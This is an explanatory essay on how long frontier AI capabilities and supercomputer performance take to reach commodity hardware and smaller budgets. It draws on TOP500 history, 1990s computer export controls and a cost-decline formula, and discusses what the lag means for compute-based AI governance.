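# The lag between frontier and commodity compute, and the time it gives governance

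## What the lag is and why it matters for oversight

New AI capabilities usually appear first in the models for which large developers have used the most computing power. Smaller companies, universities and individuals get them later, as chips become cheaper and training methods improve, or when someone publishes a model that has them. This delay is the lag. It matters to governments because rules for a handful of large developers cover a capability only while those developers alone have it.

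For example, OpenAI, one of the largest developers, released o1-mini in September 2024, and it correctly answered 60% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A little over four months later, in January 2025, a model from the mid-sized Chinese company DeepSeek reached 62%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek's model had about 33 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. A single top-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run a model of that size, and DeepSeek published the parameters, so individuals got the capability on the same day as the company's own customers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models more often tune them to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

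### Compute and the three lags

Compute is both the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model and the hardware that does it. Researchers measure a training run by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, and a machine by its FLOP per second. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) count compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and note that skilled people are needed to combine them.

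During training, a model learns from large volumes of data, which takes far more compute than any single later use. Running a model, called inference, means giving it an input and getting an output. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, although running copies for millions of users takes up most AI compute overall. So a person who could never afford to train a model can often afford to run one, if the developer releases a copy. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, while anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them and modify them.

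The frontier can mean the most capable models, the largest training runs or the fastest machines at a given date, so an estimate of the lag should specify which. Commodity compute is whatever an individual, small firm or university can buy or rent within a stated budget. The budget matters because a $2,500 graphics card and a $1 million cloud contract lead to very different lags.

There are three lags to keep apart:

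- The **hardware lag** is the time until an ordinary machine matches the speed of an earlier top supercomputer.
- The **training lag** is the time until a given smaller budget can train a model as good as an earlier frontier model.
- The **running lag** is the time until anyone can download a model as good as an earlier frontier model and run it on stated hardware.

The running lag in the GPQA example was about four months, but training lags can be much longer. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the engineer Andrej Karpathy about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for roughly $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat its score in three hours on one eight-chip machine, for about $73. The training lag on GPT-2 was therefore about seven years for someone with a budget of that size.

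### How falling costs spread a capability

The usual account of why capabilities spread comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It starts with money. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for hardware price-performance. Those operations buy a level of performance, p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Putting one inside the other gives

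p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is what the model can do in practice, such as solving coding problems. Pilz and colleagues treat a model as gaining "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain level, and they assume that the developer has enough training data.

Both functions improve with time. At time t+1, the same money buys more operations than at time t, and the same number of operations yields more performance. A fixed investment i therefore reaches a higher performance p, which is called the performance effect. Because performance rises with spending, it also takes less money to reach a fixed p, which is called the access effect. On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, both effects describe the same movement of the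 curve, with the performance effect measured upward and the access effect measured to the left.

Pilz and colleagues describe three actors: a large compute investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and a compute-limited actor such as an individual. Their diagram has no scale, so suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the three can spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls a hundredfold in each period.

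| Time | Cost of training a model with Capability X | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | $1 billion | Nobody |
| t = 1 | $10 million | The large investor |
| t = 2 | $100,000 | The large investor and the secondary actor |
| t = 3 | $1,000 | All three |

The secondary actor's training lag for a dangerous capability X is one period, and the individual's is two. The large investor's money still buys 10,000 times as many operations as the individual's at every date, so the large investor will probably be the first to reach any capability beyond X. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time the secondary actor reaches X, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous capability, Y. A regulator at t = 2 therefore has to deal with X among a growing number of actors and with Y at the frontier.

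### Three assumptions that do not hold

For simplicity, the model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that every actor benefits equally from improvements, and that actors have only the capabilities of models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax each of these assumptions.

Spending at the frontier has risen. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. When a leading developer spends more, it reaches each new capability sooner, but the date when a developer with a small, fixed budget can reach it doesn't change. Rising frontier spending therefore lengthens the training lag.

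Researchers disagree about whether the lag also preserves the leader's advantage in performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. Prediction error falls ever more slowly as compute grows, so in the paper's model the difference in error between the two developers grows to a peak and then shrinks toward zero. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this result depends on the measure of performance. The difference eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, but it lasts on a measure without one, unless that measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In chess, for example, a budget smartphone can now beat any human champion, so it has caught up with larger machines as measured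 by wins against people, but more compute can still give an engine an advantage over other engines.

The capability gap between two models, meaning the difference in their scores on a given date, can shrink while the lag between them, measured in years, grows. A closing gap is therefore easy to mistake for a shortening lag. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that hardware and algorithms together multiply the effective compute (operations adjusted for better algorithms) available on a fixed budget by about 3.9 a year, and that rising investment takes the leader's rate to about 14. At those rates, the leader reaches 1,000 times the starting level after 2.6 years and a developer with a fixed budget does so after 5.1, a lag of about two and a half years. At a million times the starting level, the lag is almost five years, though the two developers' error scores may by then be hard to tell apart.

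The assumption of equal access to improvements fails for at least two reasons. First, developers keep methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Second, some improvements do less for small budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and by a factor of 29 at a more demanding one. The test models were tiny, so the figures for frontier scale are extrapolations, but the pattern suggests that a small developer should not expect the full headline rate of progress.

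Developer skill can shorten the lag. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Among smaller models, however, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. A training lag estimated for a $1 million budget is therefore an average over teams of very unequal skill, and the best teams will reach a given capability sooner than the estimate suggests.

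The third assumption matters most for policy. People routinely use models they did not train, through a developer's paid service, by downloading published parameters or, in the worst case, by stealing them. A developer that sells access can refuse a customer or withdraw access later, but it loses that control once it publishes the parameters. The training lag then stops mattering for that model's capabilities, because the remaining barrier is the hardware needed to run a copy.

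### Why regulators turned to compute

Governments could try to regulate AI through data, algorithms, people or finished models. Policy writers now generally justify choosing compute with a four-part argument from Sastry and colleagues.

Four features of compute make it practical to attach legal duties to training runs above a stated amount of compute. Large-scale compute is *detectable*. In early 2024 a leading AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and drew as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, in buildings that need permits and heavy cooling. Compute is *excludable* because people must own or rent a chip to use it, and the owner can refuse. Published algorithms can't be controlled this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up their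 speed, whereas engineering talent has no good unit of measurement. Its *supply is concentrated*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in overseeing AI through compute. Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing, and an owner could put one underground. Training might in future be split across many sites. Compute is also only a rough proxy for danger. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, and biological tools of that kind could be misused.

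The lag also limits what controls on compute can do. These properties, especially detectability, belong to large clusters, and an inspector won't notice a gaming card in someone's bedroom. Controlling compute works well for a capability that needs thousands of chips, but becomes less effective as ordinary machines become able to provide the same capability.

### Oversight while few actors hold a capability

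Suppose Capability X is the ability to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. At t = 1 in the table, only the large investor has models with X, so a regulator can cover them all by inspecting that investor. At t = 3 there may be thousands of such models, too many to inspect. This is why Pilz and colleagues claim that overseeing large compute investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless actors the "critical period". They want governments to use this period to prepare, for instance by requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Developers would test their models and report what they find. The leader could also use its stronger model to look for software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

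Two things limit this. Some capabilities may favour the attacker so much that a better model helps little in defence, and Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a likely case. Developers may also fail to notice a dangerous capability until the model is already in wide use, when part of the lag has passed. The window for protective action opens only after someone has noticed the capability and decided on a response, so it is always shorter than the lag. It may be very short once a capability runs on home machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the number of people with access to such models in the billions.

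The opposing concern is that oversight is easiest while a few firms hold a power that nobody else has. Fogelson and colleagues note that firms or nations able to keep up exponential spending could dictate terms of use and extract profits from everyone downstream. Oversight may make this worse. Sastry and colleagues report the objection that licences for large-scale compute would raise barriers to competitors, centralise power and invite regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms come to steer the regulator. They recommend excluding small-scale compute from the controls. That protects universities and hobbyists, but it does little for mid-sized firms that want to become large developers and does not reduce the power that comes from being first.

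Whether a longer lag is worth the temporary inequality it brings depends partly on how the harm occurs. If a single reckless user could cause a catastrophe, every new holder adds to the danger, and a longer lag justifies much more inequality. If safety depends on many defenders having good tools, faster spread may protect people. It also matters whether the harm requires only a fixed level of capability, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. If so, overseeing the leaders gives only temporary protection, because others will eventually reach that level. If more capability always brings more power, overseeing the leaders stays useful for much longer, but power also stays concentrated for just as long.

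## Measuring how far ordinary machines trail supercomputers

The hardware lag is the easiest of the three to measure, because computer scientists have run the same speed test on the world's fastest machines for decades and published the scores. This lag doesn't account for better algorithms, so it can't show when a smaller developer could train a given model.

### How to count the years

The procedure has four steps:

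1. Choose a benchmark and a number precision, and use the same ones for both machines.
2. Define the ordinary machine by price or by rank, such as "a graphics card under $1,000" or "the 500th fastest computer in the world".
3. Look up the old supercomputer's score and the date when it first achieved it.
4. Find the earliest date when a machine that fits the definition reached that score, and subtract.

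The usual benchmark is Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a large set of simultaneous equations. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, so a million equations take about 6.7 × 10¹⁷. A machine that finishes in 667 seconds runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or one petaflop. A gigaflop is 10⁹ FLOP per second, a teraflop 10¹² and an exaflop 10¹⁸. According to Meuer and Gietl's *Supercomputers*, the rules for ranking supercomputers require 64-bit numbers throughout and forbid shortcuts that reduce the arithmetic.

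If no ordinary machine has caught up yet, the remaining wait has to be estimated. Suppose the old supercomputer is R times as fast as today's ordinary machine, and ordinary machines get faster by a factor g each year. The wait is then

ln R / ln g years.

A hundredfold difference is a lag of 6.6 years if ordinary machines double in speed every year, but 20 years if they improve by 26% a year. Most disagreements about future hardware lags are about how fast ordinary machines will improve.

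### From first place to last on the TOP500

The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the world's fastest known computers by Linpack score. Meuer, who co-founded the list, and Gietl gave a rule of thumb in 2012: a computer takes six to eight years to fall from first place to last, and a notebook matches its performance eight to ten years after that.

The first half of the rule worked well for ASCI Red, which Intel built for American nuclear weapons research. It took first place in June 1997 with 1.068 teraflops, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) lists the last-place machine in June 2005 at 1.166 teraflops. More recent top-ranked machines have taken much longer to fall to the bottom of the list.

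| Former leader | Score | Last place had passed it by | Lag, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, June 1997 | 1.07 teraflops | June 2005 | 8 years |
| Roadrunner, June 2008 | about 1 petaflop | June 2020 | 12 years |
| Tianhe-1A, November 2010 | 2.57 petaflops | June 2026 | 15½ years |

The lag in the second row is slightly too long. The last-place machine scored 1.23 petaflops in June 2020 (TOP500, 2020), but every machine on the list had already passed one petaflop by June 2019, so the lag was closer to eleven years. The third row compares Tianhe-1A's score with the last-place score of 2.66 petaflops in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

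The comparison has to use the old machine's original score, not how long the machine stayed on the list, because upgrades can extend that time. Engineers gave ASCI Red faster chips partway through its life, and it was still among the 500 fastest nine years after it was first turned on, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*.

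The lag has grown because last place is improving more slowly. Meuer and Gietl found that its score was doubling every 13 months, but between June 2020 and June 2026 it rose only from 1.23 to 2.66 petaflops. That is about 14% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than five years. The journalist 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports 2.857 petaflops for November 2026. Japan's K Computer scored 3.7 times as much, 10.51 petaflops, in November 2011. At 14% a year, last place will need another ten years to match it, for a lag of about 25 years.

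Long extrapolations from the TOP500 list have a mixed record. In 1997, when ASCI Red was the only teraflop machine, Meuer correctly predicted that every machine on the list would reach a teraflop by 2005. HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008) reports that by then Meuer was projecting an all-petaflop list for June 2016. That took three years longer, because growth had begun to slow at about the time of the forecast.

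Erich Strohmaier, the list's other founder, blames the end of Dennard scaling, according to The Next Platform (2019). Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chipmakers could raise speeds without overheating the chip. Once that stopped, faster machines needed more chips and more electricity.

Buyers also replace machines less often. The last machine on the June 2005 list would have ranked 299th six months earlier, while the last machine on the June 2026 list would have ranked 476th. Only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). The list's organisers say that more and more new hardware is going into large AI clusters, several of the biggest of which are not on the list. Some of the growth in the lag therefore reflects who buys machines and submits scores, rather than what a given sum of money can buy.

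A machine's rank on the list is a poor proxy for its buyer's budget. *Five Trends*, a set of slides drawing on the list's first years, attributes annual performance growth of 1.82-fold to a 1.30-fold increase in the number of processors and a 1.40-fold increase in their speed. Buyers who add processors usually spend more. In 1993 the first-place machine was about 150 times as fast as the last. At 1.82-fold a year, last place would reach that top speed in about eight years, but a buyer who could only replace old processors with the same number of new ones would need fifteen.

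KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, gives a sense of last-place performance today. It scores 3.05 petaflops and draws 46 kilowatts. Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest computer in 2010, scored 2.57 petaflops and drew 4,040 kilowatts. About fifteen years later, a university could run an equivalent machine on roughly a ninetieth of the electricity.

### ASCI Red against a graphics card

A consumer graphics card is a stricter test of the lag than the last-place machine on a list of supercomputers, but the result depends on numerical precision. AMD's Radeon HD 4850, which went on sale in 2008 for $199, could perform a trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives a lag of eleven years. But Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, and at that precision the card ran at only about a fifth of its 32-bit speed.

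Nvidia's GeForce GTX Titan, launched in February 2013 for $999, had a theoretical 64-bit speed of about 1.3 teraflops, which puts the lag at nearly sixteen years. The true lag may have been a little longer, because ASCI Red's score was measured, while the Titan's figure is a maximum that real programs don't reach.

The lag can get longer again as newer products arrive. Nvidia's GTX 1080 of 2016 was much faster than the Titan in games, but its 64-bit speed was below 0.3 teraflops because games have little use for that precision and Nvidia had kept the circuits for it to a minimum. A comparison using only the newest gaming card in 2016 would therefore have shown ASCI Red still ahead.

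Meuer and Gietl forecast that notebooks would reach a teraflop in 2015, 18 years after ASCI Red reached that speed. By their own figures, a powerful notebook ran at 70 gigaflops at the start of 2012, six times the speed of four years earlier. At that rate, notebooks would need almost six more years to gain the remaining factor of 14 and would reach a teraflop around the end of 2017. Meuer and Gietl based their forecast on a fit to the longer record of the TOP500 list, where performance had grown faster.

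### The Cray-2 against the iPad 2

The Cray-2 was the world's fastest computer in 1985, and the iPad 2, a tablet Apple launched in 2011, is often said to match it. Taken at face value, this comparison implies a lag of 26 years. Meuer and Gietl give the prices as $22 million and $500, a fall by a factor of 44,000.

Jack Dongarra, who created Linpack, had tested only one of the tablet's two processor cores when the story appeared. insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011) quotes an estimate of 1.5 to 1.65 gigaflops for the full device. *Small and Powerful*, published in Our Tennessee by Dongarra's university, makes a more careful comparison, stating that the iPad 2 would match a Cray-2 with four processors, whereas the record-holder of 1985 had eight. Meuer and Gietl put the tablet at two-thirds of the Cray's speed. By the procedure above, the iPad 2 had therefore not caught up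 with the fastest Cray-2, and the lag for tablets was more than 26 years.

Software was part of the difficulty. In their slides *Anatomy of a Globally Recursive Embedded LINPACK Benchmark*, Dongarra and Luszczek (2012) explain that Apple's mathematics library did not work for the purpose and that the standard alternative was not available for the device. They had to work out details of the chip by experiment and then write code to suit it, so an ordinary owner could not have got that speed from the tablet.

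The lag is also longer than in the ASCI Red case because a tablet is a much weaker kind of ordinary machine. Meuer and Gietl's figures imply that a powerful notebook reached about 12 gigaflops in early 2008, several times the speed of the Cray-2. For such notebooks, the lag was therefore at most 23 years, and probably several years less. Estimates that supercomputers reach consumers after 25 years and after 11 years can both be correct, because they refer to different consumers and different arithmetic.

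### How precision, memory and interconnect change the answer

AI developers usually train models with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, because neural networks tolerate small rounding errors and a chip can do many more calculations per second with short numbers than with long ones. The TOP500 ranks machines by 64-bit performance, so it can mislead about their performance on AI work. China's LineShine leads the list with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the American El Capitan with 1.809. On HPL-MxP, a version of the test that allows lower precision for much of the work, El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaflops and LineShine is fourth with 7.9. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes LineShine's lower place on this test to its lack of separate chips for low-precision work.

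The gain from lower precision varies widely between machines. LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast on the mixed-precision test as on ordinary Linpack, but a SoftBank system built from Nvidia's B200 chips runs 24 times as fast and moves from 21st place to seventh. When the last-place machine's speed was doubling every 13 months, a 24-fold gain took about five years. At the recent growth rate of 14% a year, it would take 25. Comparing an old machine's 64-bit speed with a new one's 16-bit speed can therefore misstate the lag by decades.

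In 2013 the GTX Titan, a consumer card, could match ASCI Red's speed on small problems, but it had too little memory to hold the largest problems that ASCI Red could. The card had 6 gigabytes. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* gives ASCI Red nearly 600 gigabytes when it was first completed, while the TOP500's history of the machine gives 1,212. Matching that memory would have taken between 100 and 200 cards. At $999 each, the cards alone would have cost at least $100,000.

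Those cards would also have to exchange data over an interconnect, the network between processors. Linpack does little to test memory or the network, as Meuer and Gietl acknowledge. A second benchmark, HPCG, makes processors fetch scattered data and wait for it, as many scientific programs do. El Capitan manages 17.4 petaflops on HPCG, about 1% of its Linpack score. Japan's older Fugaku has less than a third of the Linpack speed of Frontier, an American machine, but beats it on HPCG by 16.0 petaflops to 14.1. For such work, a machine with fast memory can stay near the front for years after its Linpack rank has fallen.

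To measure the hardware lag for AI soundly, researchers would therefore need to use 16-bit speed, check that the ordinary machine has enough memory for the model, and include the network in the price if one machine is not enough.

### AI supercomputers and the price of chips

The machines that matter most for frontier training have grown much faster than the TOP500. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an analysis of 500 systems built from 2019 to 2025, found that their computing speed doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

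Much of this progress comes from higher spending. Speed doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year, while cost doubled each year. Speed per dollar therefore rose by only about 26% a year, doubling every three years, and that is the only improvement available to a buyer with a fixed budget.

The formula gives very long lags for Colossus. A university with $70 million to spend has a hundredth of xAI's budget, so it would need 20 years of such progress to buy the same speed. Someone with $7,000 has a millionth of the budget and would need 60 years. The 60-year figure is not a forecast, because no trend in chips has lasted that long unchanged, and a further move to lower precision would shorten both lags. But hardware gets cheaper too slowly to explain much of why published models lag by only a few months. Those short lags come from better algorithms and from developers giving their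 models away.

Companies' share of AI supercomputing has risen quickly, while the share held by governments and universities has shrunk. The United States has about 75% of the total speed in the dataset, and China has 15%. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by 翁, five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. Many smaller developers must therefore rent from the same few companies that train frontier models or supply those who do.

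For consumers, progress per dollar has recently been slower still. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in October 2022 at $1,599 and the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. Their 32-bit speeds are 83 and 105 teraflops, or about 52 gigaflops per dollar for each card. But the newer card has a third more memory and reads it almost 80% faster. Memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed for running a language model at home, because the card has to read the model's parameters again for roughly every word it produces.

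Those are list prices, and shops have often charged considerably more for the RTX 5090. The price of ordinary PC memory also more than doubled within a few months in late 2025, as AI data centres bought a growing share of the world's supply. Rental prices had been falling until then, with an hour on an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, dropping from over $4 to between $2 and $3 by 2025. So commodity compute became more expensive for people building their own machines, even though the long-run cost of an operation has fallen.

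The same formula converts a price rise into years of lag. If a card costs 40% more than expected and price-performance improves by 26% a year, a buyer with a fixed budget falls back by ln 1.4 / ln 1.26, or about a year and a half. A doubling of the price sets the buyer back three years. Analysts should estimate the hardware lag using the price a buyer would actually pay on the date in question, and redo the estimate when prices move this much.

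### Export controls that tried to keep up

The United States has already tried to base regulation on this lag. During and after the Cold War, exporters needed a government licence to sell powerful computers to countries that might use them to design weapons or break codes. Officials had to set a speed above which a computer required a licence, and ordinary computers kept exceeding it.

The unit was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated it from a machine's specifications instead of timing it on a real task. They took the number of operations that each processor could in theory perform, and multiplied it by a factor for the length of the numbers,

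1/3 + (word length in bits)/96,

which is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit ones. They then added up the processors, giving additional ones less weight. A processor that could perform 600 million 32-bit operations per second would thus count as 400 MTOPS. The measure had the merit that a manufacturer could work it out before building anything. But it said little about memory or about how well a machine would run a particular program.

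*Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, set out a test for choosing the threshold. The threshold must be above the speed of computers that the government can't realistically control because they are small, cheap, numerous and sold through many dealers. It must also be below the speed that important military uses require. If the first speed rises above the second, no threshold can work.

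Suppose that uncontrollable machines reach 5,000 MTOPS and the least demanding important military use needs 10,000. Any threshold between the two passes the test. If ordinary machines double in speed every 13 months, as last place on the TOP500 then did, the range closes in 13 months, and officials can then protect only uses that need more than 10,000 MTOPS. The upper limit is also flexible, since a weapons designer can often accept a coarser simulation or wait longer for the result.

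In early 1994 the government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four groups. Allies could buy almost anything, while embargoed states could buy almost nothing. The hard cases were in the third group, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The licence thresholds for this group rose as follows.

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
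|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or about 1.7-fold a year, close to the growth rate of the TOP500 at the time. But the increases were badly timed, because officials left the thresholds unchanged for almost four years and then had to raise them five times in two and a half.

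Congress slowed the process with a 1997 law that required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any buyer in the third group. Any increase in that threshold had to wait 180 days for congressional review. With speeds doubling every 13 months, ordinary computers became almost 40% faster during each wait. Congress later cut the period to 60 days.

Apple ran into the delay in August 1999, when it launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for the general public. The processor could perform eight 32-bit operations at once, so a 500-megahertz version came to roughly 2,700 MTOPS on a simplified calculation. President Clinton had announced an increase to 6,500 in July, but the review kept the old notification threshold in force until January 2000. As a result, a measure meant for weapons laboratories applied to a computer for designers and students.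 Apple used this in an advertisement that surrounded the computer with tanks and called it a weapon, though the company could still sell it in most of the world.

Clustering was a deeper problem, because a buyer could order many computers that were each below the threshold and connect them with ordinary network equipment, without any licence officer seeing a supercomputer exported. Strohmaier and Dongarra (2005) observed in *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* that clusters of PCs and workstations had become the prevalent design in many fields of high-performance computing by the first half of the 2000s.

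In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials had relaxed the controls in 1996 without good evidence about what was available abroad or a proper assessment of what other countries could do with faster machines. In 2000 it called the system ineffective, largely because of clustering and the weakness of MTOPS as a measure. In 2002 it objected again that the government had not adequately justified raising the threshold, this time to 190,000 MTOPS. It was consistent to criticise both the controls and their relaxation, because a threshold can be too low to enforce and still protect something valuable. Raising it in that case concedes that it can't be enforced but doesn't address the danger. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only 64-bit floating-point operations.

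The episode is good evidence that a fixed hardware threshold goes out of date within a few years, and that a slow procedure for revising it makes the problem worse. Officials could have scheduled reviews in advance, using the growth rate of ordinary machines, instead of waiting for manufacturers to complain. LineShine suggests that hardware restrictions are also limited by a country's ability to make its own processors. China built it from domestic processors when it could not buy American accelerators, and the machine now ranks first on the TOP500. Its lower rank at mixed precision suggests that the restrictions may still hold China back in the arithmetic that AI uses, though one machine is weak evidence either way.

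The comparison with AI training fails in several ways. The export rules applied to the speed of a machine, whereas rules for AI developers generally count the total operations in a training run, so using a slower computer for longer doesn't avoid them. Clustering ordinary machines is also harder for frontier training, which makes an AI regulator's task easier in this respect than that of the licence officers of the 1990s. Matching the 16-bit speed of Colossus would take about a million RTX 5090s, which would cost $2 billion at list price and still lack the fast connections that training needs.

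In another respect the task is harder for AI. Those officers tracked ordinary computers as they approached a military requirement that stayed roughly constant, whereas better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability each year. The two limits in Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's test therefore move towards each other, and the range between them can close even if chips stop improving.

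## Estimating when a smaller budget can repeat a frontier training run

Cheaper chips alone would leave a university decades behind the largest developers, because a fixed sum buys only about 26% more computing speed each year. But better methods and data let a developer match an old model's performance with fewer operations, which cuts the training lag from decades to years. The number of years depends mainly on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that rate range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

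### The formula

Suppose a frontier run costs C dollars and a smaller developer has a budget of B dollars. Let r be the factor by which the cost of a given performance falls each year. After t years that performance costs C/rᵗ, and the smaller developer can afford it once C/rᵗ = B. Solving for t gives

lag = ln(C/B) / ln r.

The factor r is the product of a hardware factor and an algorithmic one. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the price-performance of the graphics chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year. If better algorithms also divide the compute needed by 3 each year, r is 4.2.

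If the cost of repeating a $100 million frontier run falls by a factor of r = 4.2 each year, a developer with $10 million has to wait ln 10 / ln 4.2, or 1.6 years. With $1 million the wait is 3.2 years, and with $1,000 it is 8 years. If r is only 2.5, the waits are 2.5, 5 and 12.6 years.

Errors in the budget matter less than errors in r. Doubling the budget shortens the lag by about half a year at r = 4.2, whatever the starting sum, while using r = 2.5 instead of 4.2 lengthens every lag by more than half. The formula also assumes that the whole budget goes into one successful run. A developer who spends half the money on experiments and failed attempts should enter half the budget, which adds about half a year to the lag. The formula estimates only when a run becomes affordable, and someone must also want the model and have the skill to train it.

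That is the lag behind a single frontier model. If frontier spending grows by a factor of g each year, the lag grows by ln g / ln r years for each year later a frontier model is trained. With g = 2.5 and r = 4.2, that is about 0.6 years. At that growth rate, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $100 million in 2023 to $1.6 billion in 2026. A developer with $1 million would need 5.1 years to match the 2026 run, compared with 3.2 years for the 2023 run.

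The growth rate of spending is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every two years, which at the same r would add only three months to the lag each year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's "meek models" paper assumes 3.6-fold annual growth and an r of about 3.9, which together add more than eleven months a year.

Epoch AI argues that better algorithms have so far sped up this growth, even though they let developers do the same work for less money, because each improvement raises what a very large run can achieve and so makes one more attractive to pay for. The history of ordinary computing suggests that the trend may not continue forever. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000, then shrank relative to the economy as the market became saturated. If frontier spending levels off in the same way, the training lag will stop lengthening.

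### What smaller budgets buy

Converting a small budget to chip time makes it easier to compare with a frontier run. Nvidia's H100 rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, and its top speed with 16-bit numbers is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table assumes a price of $2.50 an hour and a training program that achieves 40% of the chip's top speed.

| Budget | H100 time | Training compute | Lag behind a $100 million run, r = 4.2 | The same, r = 2.5 |
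|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 400 hours | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8.0 years | 12.6 years |
| $15,000 | eight chips for a month | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6.1 years | 9.6 years |
| $1 million | 400,000 hours | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.2 years | 5.0 years |
| $10 million | 4 million hours | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Even $10 million would not buy that much compute at these prices, so a smaller developer can match GPT-4 only by using better methods.

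Academic experiments on training methods often sit at or below the bottom of this range. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago tested improvements on small language models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a team member's account of the work, gives the model's size as about 165 million parameters, a tenth of the full GPT-2. The team left out the mixture of experts, an important design, because it had too little compute to build and test a full version.

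DeepSeek is an example of what a mid-sized company can do. Sanderson and colleagues report that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost $5.6 million to $8.4 million. This estimate excludes salaries, data and all earlier experiments, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

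### Testing the formula on past cases

If the cost of reaching the same performance falls by a factor of F in t years, r is F to the power 1/t.

| Performance | Earlier cost | Later cost | Years between | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy on ImageNet | $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | 4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million (2020) | a tenth of that (2022) | 2 | 3.2 |
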